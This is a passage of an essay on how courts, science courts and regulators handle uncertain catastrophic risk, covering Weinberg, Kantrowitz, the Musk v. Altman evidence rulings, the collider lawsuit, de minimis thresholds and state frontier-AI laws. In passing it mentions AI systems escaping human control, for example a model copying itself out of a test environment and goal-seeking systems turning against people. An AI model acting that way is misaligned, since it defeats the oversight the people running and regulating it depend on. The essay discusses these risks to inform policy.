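Opponents of an AI company would be at a greater disadvantage because much of the evidence is confidential. A judge can reduce this disadvantage by ordering the company to hand over documents and letting the other side's experts read them under a duty of secrecy. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic has that kind of access to the evidence behind METR's November assessment.

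Weinberg also wanted ordinary citizens to take part in the debate. He thought American reactors were safer than Soviet ones partly because the American public could ask awkward questions. His main evidence was that American reactors had containment shells, which Soviet ones at first lacked, though he admitted that an influential advisory committee might explain the difference. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the containment shell kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

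He acknowledged that public debate could frighten people about very unlikely accidents, and that the resulting political pressure could force a decision before scientists had finished their work, as he feared would happen with emergency cooling. He still concluded that in a democracy the public's right to join the debate is as great as the public demands.

The New York City Council held a public hearing on AI in October 2026. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former insiders warned of losing control of AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk is. "More likely than not" is also the standard of proof in an American civil trial, where a judge or jury would have had to weigh the evidence for the claim and rule on it. Council members could question the witnesses but did not have to decide who was right.

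### The science court

Weinberg reserved adversary procedure for questions beyond science. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted to use it for scientific facts as well. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, traces the idea from Kantrowitz's first proposal in 1967. Scientists on each side of a dispute would argue their case and cross-examine each other before judges who were scientists from other fields. The judges would publish the facts both sides accepted, their findings on the disputed ones, and the points they could not resolve. They would not say what the government should do.

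President Ford's administration set up a task force on the science court in 1976, and about 250 people attended a meeting on it that September in Leesburg, Virginia. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial run. But Jimmy Carter took office that month, and his administration had other priorities. The governor of Minnesota then suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the utilities and their opponents never agreed to take part.

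The physicist Barry Casper objected that choosing which facts matter is itself a political decision. Other critics pointed out that anyone who understood a dispute well enough to judge it would probably have taken a side already, and that a "supreme court" of science might cut minority views off from research money. Kantrowitz believed the plan failed because neither politicians nor scientists wanted to create an institution they could not control. In 1993, a review led by Vice President Al Gore dismissed the science court because science and policy are hard to separate. Kantrowitz (1995) replied in *The Separation of Facts and Values* that "you can better separate facts and values if you try".

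The sociologist Allan Mazur, who served on the task force, ran several small trials, which he describes in *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993). One was on whether power lines harm health. The leading scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur asked two scientists who had warned of a hazard to list their factual claims, and sent the list to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable. The two scientists revised the list, and their opponents generally found the new version much better. In all the trials, separating facts from policy caused no serious problem, and the experts disagreed about less than they had thought.

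Nobody ever had the data to resolve the few disagreements that remained. Mazur therefore expected that judges would only ever report that the question could not yet be answered, and concluded that a science court does not need judges. This supports Weinberg's view that people should settle everything science can answer before dealing with the rest, but undermines his hope that a hearing would then settle the rest. Someone who must grant or refuse a licence still has to decide when the answer is unknown.

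The Forecasting Research Institute's eight weeks of discussion between worried and sceptical forecasters closely resembled Mazur's version of the science court, although he would have excluded their probabilities from the list of facts. The participants found that they had similar expectations of AI in the near future but disagreed about things no one could check. Mazur noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part in a science court, while the winning side had to be pushed. An AI company that is free to build what it likes therefore has little reason to take part unless a government requires it to.

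The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, interviewed in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), wants to revive science courts but rejects Kantrowitz's strict division between facts and values. In her version, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science*, ordinary citizens would serve as the jury and also deliberate about policy. Citizens have as much right as scientists to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, but they would first have to hear how large the risk might be. In 2026, a federal judge in California had to decide whether a jury should hear that.

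### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for turning a charity Musk had funded into a profit-making business. His lawyers' only expert on AI technology was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell's testimony. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that the company called his views "speculative" and "alarmist", although Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Signing the statement is consistent with thinking extinction irrelevant to a dispute over a charity, but harder to reconcile with calling the worry alarmist.

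At a hearing on March 13, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years. Over the decade, that comes to between 10 and 26 percent. The lawyer argued that the figures had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their families. Local News Matters reports that Musk's lawyers gave no figure of their own and said Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that a risk exists.

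Under the federal rules, a judge must check that an expert is qualified and that the testimony is relevant and reliable. A judge may also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied these rules in *Pretrial Order No. 2* on March 25, 2026. She found Russell qualified and ruled separately on his four opinions.

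| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted | Relevant to Musk's case |
| Without more progress in understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks | Admitted | Relevant to Musk's case |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite the risks | Admitted | Russell's experience, and evidence of huge private investment |
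| If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic | Excluded | Cited other people's extinction probabilities, which Russell did not adopt; unfair prejudice |

She excluded the fourth opinion on the narrow ground that the extinction probabilities were hearsay, meaning statements by people who would not be in court for the other side to question. An expert may often rely on hearsay to form an opinion, but may not simply repeat it to the jury. Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities, so nobody in the courtroom would have been answerable for them.

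In the same order, the judge wrote that another of Musk's experts had adequately explained a number that rested on judgement, his estimate that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. She added that the issue was not whether she agreed with it. An expert with a reasoned estimate of extinction risk might therefore have overcome the hearsay objection. Russell's fourth opinion, as he worded it, was a conditional claim about what could happen and contained no number, but the judge excluded it along with the probabilities he had borrowed to support it.

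Testimony about extinction might have been excluded even if it had avoided numbers. On April 30, before the jury came in, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that everyone could die because of AI and that jurors should hear about it. The judge refused to allow testimony about extinction. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

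Russell testified on May 4 about dangers such as discrimination, lost jobs and misinformation. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that he also called the "winner take all" struggle over AI a threat to humanity. He described a tension between safety and the pursuit of human-level AI, but eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that he had not assessed OpenAI's safety policies. His testimony therefore could not show that the company had broken a promise.

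The rules kept the jurors from hearing about extinction from an expert, but they heard about it from Musk, a party to the case who owned a rival AI company. He testified that he had worried AI "could also kill everyone" when he conceived of OpenAI. A witness is allowed to describe his own fears to explain his actions, but jurors might not separate his motives from the facts he claims.

On May 18 the nine jurors took two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, DW explains, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

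Gonzalez Rogers decided what one jury needed to hear about a broken promise, so nobody can fairly cite this case as a ruling that AI extinction is unscientific or unlikely. Other judges don't have to follow her evidence ruling, and in a case about the danger itself, a judge would find it much harder to exclude the probability of catastrophe as a distraction.

### Harm already done

Courts more often deal with harm that has already happened, and the standard of proof lets them decide even when scientists cannot determine the cause. Suppose a nuclear worker with a career total of 10 rads dies of cancer. INWORKS found that such a dose raises the cancer death rate by 4.7 percent. Radiation therefore causes about 4.7 of every 104.7 cancer deaths among such workers, which makes the probability that it caused this one 4.5 percent. The family has to show that radiation more likely than not caused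 the death, which would take a dose large enough to more than double the death rate, or over 200 rads.

The family would lose, and so would every other family in the same position, even though radiation had caused about one in 22 of the deaths. *Uncertainty*, an introduction to essays by Weinberg and others, describes Victor Bond's proposal to use this fraction, the "probability of causation," to decide who gets compensation. The proposal gives courts a consistent rule, but only where epidemiologists have measured the effect at some dose.

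Without a scientific answer, a judge has to rely on the witnesses. In *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg suggested that judges treat scientific witnesses like any others, and assess them by their record, their behaviour and whether they contradict themselves. He cited a Kansas judge who had settled a radiation case this way. The method is reasonable for deciding whom to believe, but a consistent and honest witness can still be wrong about radiation.

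Lawsuits for damages would not help after an extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The threat of damages also does little to deter smaller catastrophes, since a company cannot pay more than it owns. Anyone who wants a court to deal with such a danger has to ask it to act before the harm occurs.

### Two attempts to stop a technology

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider until its safety was reviewed more thoroughly. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. American environmental law applies only to major federal actions, and the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the collider. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It said that Wagner had to show a credible threat of harm but had shown only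 a speculative fear, and that the American government did not control the collider.

The appeals court required a credible threat, which set a minimum probability without giving a number. It is unclear from the decision whether a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth would have been enough. The outcome was probably right, because the physicists had strong evidence that the collider was safe. But the judges did not reach it by examining that evidence, and they could have dismissed a well-founded warning on the same grounds.

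Eric Johnson, an American law professor, argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that courts should not avoid such cases. He acknowledged that a judge cannot check the physics and that almost everyone who can has a stake in the experiment. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't help much either if one side claims that the possible loss is infinite. Johnson therefore wanted judges to examine the people behind the safety argument. They could ask how often the argument had changed. Physicists had first said that the collider could not make black holes, then that any black holes would evaporate, and later added the argument from dense stars. Judges could also ask how common mistakes are in work of this kind, and whether careers or group loyalty might have affected anyone's judgement.

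Johnson's questions help a judge estimate the chance that a safety argument is flawed, which is one term in Ord and colleagues' formula. They do not help estimate the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A changing argument is also ambiguous evidence, since careful scientists add arguments when critics find gaps in the old ones.

A judge who applied Johnson's method to AI could consider that the companies compete with one another, that their staff own shares, and that some of their leaders say the technology could be disastrous. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that month, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, that the plaintiffs rely on California's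 laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings.

These warnings avoid one of Russell's difficulties. A litigant can generally use an opposing party's own statements against it, so the hearsay rule doesn't prevent quoting an executive against the company the executive speaks for. But a warning is evidence only of what the executive believes, and a number in it would still be a credence.

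The plaintiffs also face a different threshold from Wagner's. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and the state's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter the practice it is challenging. The plaintiffs may therefore be able to sue without proving that a catastrophe is likely. But under one California test for unfairness, judges weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, and a judge who applied this test to future models would have to decide how much weight to give a harm whose probability is unknown.

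By December 5 the suit was three weeks old, and such cases normally take months to reach a first important ruling. If this one gets that far, the judge may well rule that legislators should decide whether to ban frontier AI. Weinberg would probably have agreed, because whether to give up a useful technology to avoid an uncertain disaster is largely a question of values.

### The regulator's dilemma

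Unlike courts, regulators cannot dismiss a case because the plaintiff has no right to sue. William Ruckelshaus, who twice headed the Environmental Protection Agency, said their work had shifted from visible problems such as smog to invisible ones such as traces of poison. Scientists could tell officials what caused smog, but not how much cancer a tenth of the natural background radiation causes. The law still required officials to set a limit, a problem Weinberg called "the regulator's dilemma" in *Science and Its Limits*.

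Weinberg suggested two ways around the dilemma. The first is to improve the technology until the disputed number no longer matters, as designers had done by cutting reactor emissions to a hundredth of the legal limit. By 1985, Swedish and German engineers had designed reactors that would stay cool by natural processes alone, without pumps that might fail. He thought these designs made a serious accident perhaps a thousand times less likely.

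Rasmussen put the yearly chance of a core melt between one in 2,000 and one in 200,000. If a new design is a thousand times safer, the range becomes one in 2 million to one in 200 million. Even the pessimistic estimate for the new design is then lower than the optimistic estimate for the old one. The two estimates for the new design still differ by a factor of a hundred, but few decisions depend on which is right.

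Hinton's 10 percent and LeCun's 0.01 percent also differ by a factor of about a thousand, so a safeguard that made extinction a thousand times less likely would reduce Hinton's estimate to LeCun's present one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and his co-authors, proposes a similar safeguard, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. If it worked, nobody would need to know how often goal-seeking systems turn against people. But no law of nature guarantees that a system trained to predict will never pursue a goal, or that its users won't turn it into an agent. Rival companies could also keep building goal-seeking systems.

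In 1972 Weinberg also mentioned a colleague's idea of reducing the harm instead of the exposure. If doctors could immunise people against cancer, the effect of low doses would matter much less. For AI, faster vaccine production would make an engineered virus less deadly whether or not AI had helped to design it. Governments can pay for this without agreeing on how likely such a virus is. Faster vaccine production would do little, however, against an AI system that had many other ways to cause harm.

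### Too small to regulate

Weinberg's second way around the dilemma was to ignore exposures that are small compared with natural ones, a principle called *de minimis*. He and Howard Adler, a colleague at Oak Ridge, argued in 1978 that natural radiation cannot be very harmful, because humanity has survived it. *Science and Its Limits* gives their proposed cut-off as 20 millirems a year, which is about 20 percent of the natural background and equal to the standard deviation of that background. The NRC proposed a similar figure, 25 millirems, in 2026.

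Weinberg admitted that any such level is somewhat arbitrary, but thought that without one people would argue forever and only lawyers would benefit. He suggested treating industrial accidents with a calculated probability below one in a billion a year as acts of God, with Congress paying for damage above a set amount.

*Why De Minimis?*, a 2007 study by the legal scholar Matthew Adler, describes how American agencies apply similar cut-offs to risk. A common cut-off for chemicals that cause cancer is an extra risk of one in a million per person. Risk cut-offs are harder to use than dose cut-offs, because an inspector can measure a dose of 20 millirems but has to estimate a risk of one in a million.

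Superhuman AI has no natural background level, so the closest equivalent is the natural risk of extinction. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, which by the 3/n rule puts that risk at no more than about one in 100,000 a year. This may be too low, because only a species that has survived can make the calculation. Taking a fifth of that risk, to match the radiation rule, gives a cut-off of one in 500,000 a year. Spread over the years to 2100, Hinton's 10 percent comes to one in 700 a year, far above the cut-off, while LeCun's 0.01 percent comes to one in 740,000, which is below it. Applying the cut-off therefore requires the probability that Hinton and LeCun disagree about.

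A regulator can avoid this by setting the cut-off for something measurable, as with radiation dose. California's law on frontier AI applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Regulators could also compare a new model with those already in use, and ignore it if it is hardly more capable. But unlike natural radiation, the baseline for comparison rises with every release. If each model is 10 percent more capable than the last on some scale, 24 releases that each look negligible add up to nearly a tenfold increase. A fixed baseline would prevent this. A few years of living with chatbots is also much weaker evidence of safety than hundreds of thousands of years of living with natural radiation.

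### Laws that need no probability

American states have so far mostly regulated how AI companies behave. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing whistleblowers. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, which is far below the scale of an AI catastrophe. The law covers risks that are "foreseeable and material" but sets no numerical threshold for either term.

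New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

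Officials can enforce these rules without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. An auditor or a court can determine whether a company published its plan, ran the tests it promised and reported an incident on time. The incident reports should also provide some of the near-miss data that AI researchers lack. The weakness is that developers write their own plans, so a company can comply by following a lax one.

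The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The final version, which closely follows California's law, dropped that ban. To enforce the ban, officials would have had to decide how large the risk was and how much risk was reasonable. The Center for Progressive Reform's *If Not Science, Then What?* argues for moving away from such standards in environmental law because they invite officials to present a policy choice as a scientific finding, which Wagner calls the "science charade". Dropping the standard avoids the charade but leaves the state with less power to stop a company that openly takes a large risk.

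In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the federal government power to block risky training. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the companies. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Officials could apply most of this without estimating the probability of catastrophe. They can check whether 90 days have passed, although they would have to define "much stronger". The power to block training is different, because someone has to decide what counts as risky. Legislators could tie it to test results, for example by blocking the next training run if a model has copied itself out of a test environment. Experts would still argue about which results are alarming enough to block training, but they could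 do so before the results came in, when nobody knew which company would suffer.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The concern is that large companies will shape rules to suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. Anthropic could afford evaluators more easily than a start-up could. This is a good reason to have people outside the industry write the details, and to exempt small developers, as New York does. But it does not show that the tests are unnecessary, since a company can benefit from a rule that also protects the public.

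People who want development to stop, as Public Citizen does, can object that a wait of 60 to 90 days is too short. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can handle, doubled in less than four months between two leading models in 2025 and 2026. The wait is only half to three quarters of a four-month period in which it might double again. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing AI's effect on research, so evaluators could finish one careful study during the wait but would have little chance to follow up anything worrying.

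### Precaution

Amodei's plan is a form of precaution. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains the best-known version. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. A government that follows this rule may act on a trans-scientific question without waiting for an answer that may never come, but it still has to judge whether the threat is serious enough and what a measure is worth.

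A stricter version requires developers to prove that their technology is safe. As Weinberg pointed out, no finite experiment can prove anything harmless, so a regulator who took the requirement literally would never approve anything. In practice, regulators ask for enough evidence of safety, as the reactor boards did with "reasonable assurance", and somebody has to decide how much is enough.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strict version also contradicts itself, because precautions create risks of their own. If slowing AI down delays a cure for a disease, people might die whether or not a government slows it down, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid both choices. This argument defeats the strict version but not the milder one, which lets a government compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a catastrophe it failed to prevent.

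Chris Whipple, another contributor to the volume containing Weinberg's essay, worried about cautious assumptions inside risk estimates. If analysts double their estimate at each of five steps to be safe, the final figure is 32 times too high. Officials may then spend money on that danger and neglect a larger one that was estimated more neutrally. It is better to use the most realistic estimate at each step and add one visible margin of safety at the end. The same applies to Carlsmith's chain of premises for AI, whether the analyst tends to exaggerate the danger or play it down.

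Kantrowitz also objected that untested fears accumulate. People act on their hopes and so find out which were false, but they respond to fears with restrictions that often prevent anyone from testing those fears. This is a serious objection to banning all AI research, because a ban would also stop the experiments that show how AI systems behave. It is much weaker against a limit on the most powerful systems, since the only direct test of whether such a system would kill everyone is to build it and see. Researchers could keep testing weaker systems under such a limit, and a required wait between models would give them more time to do so.
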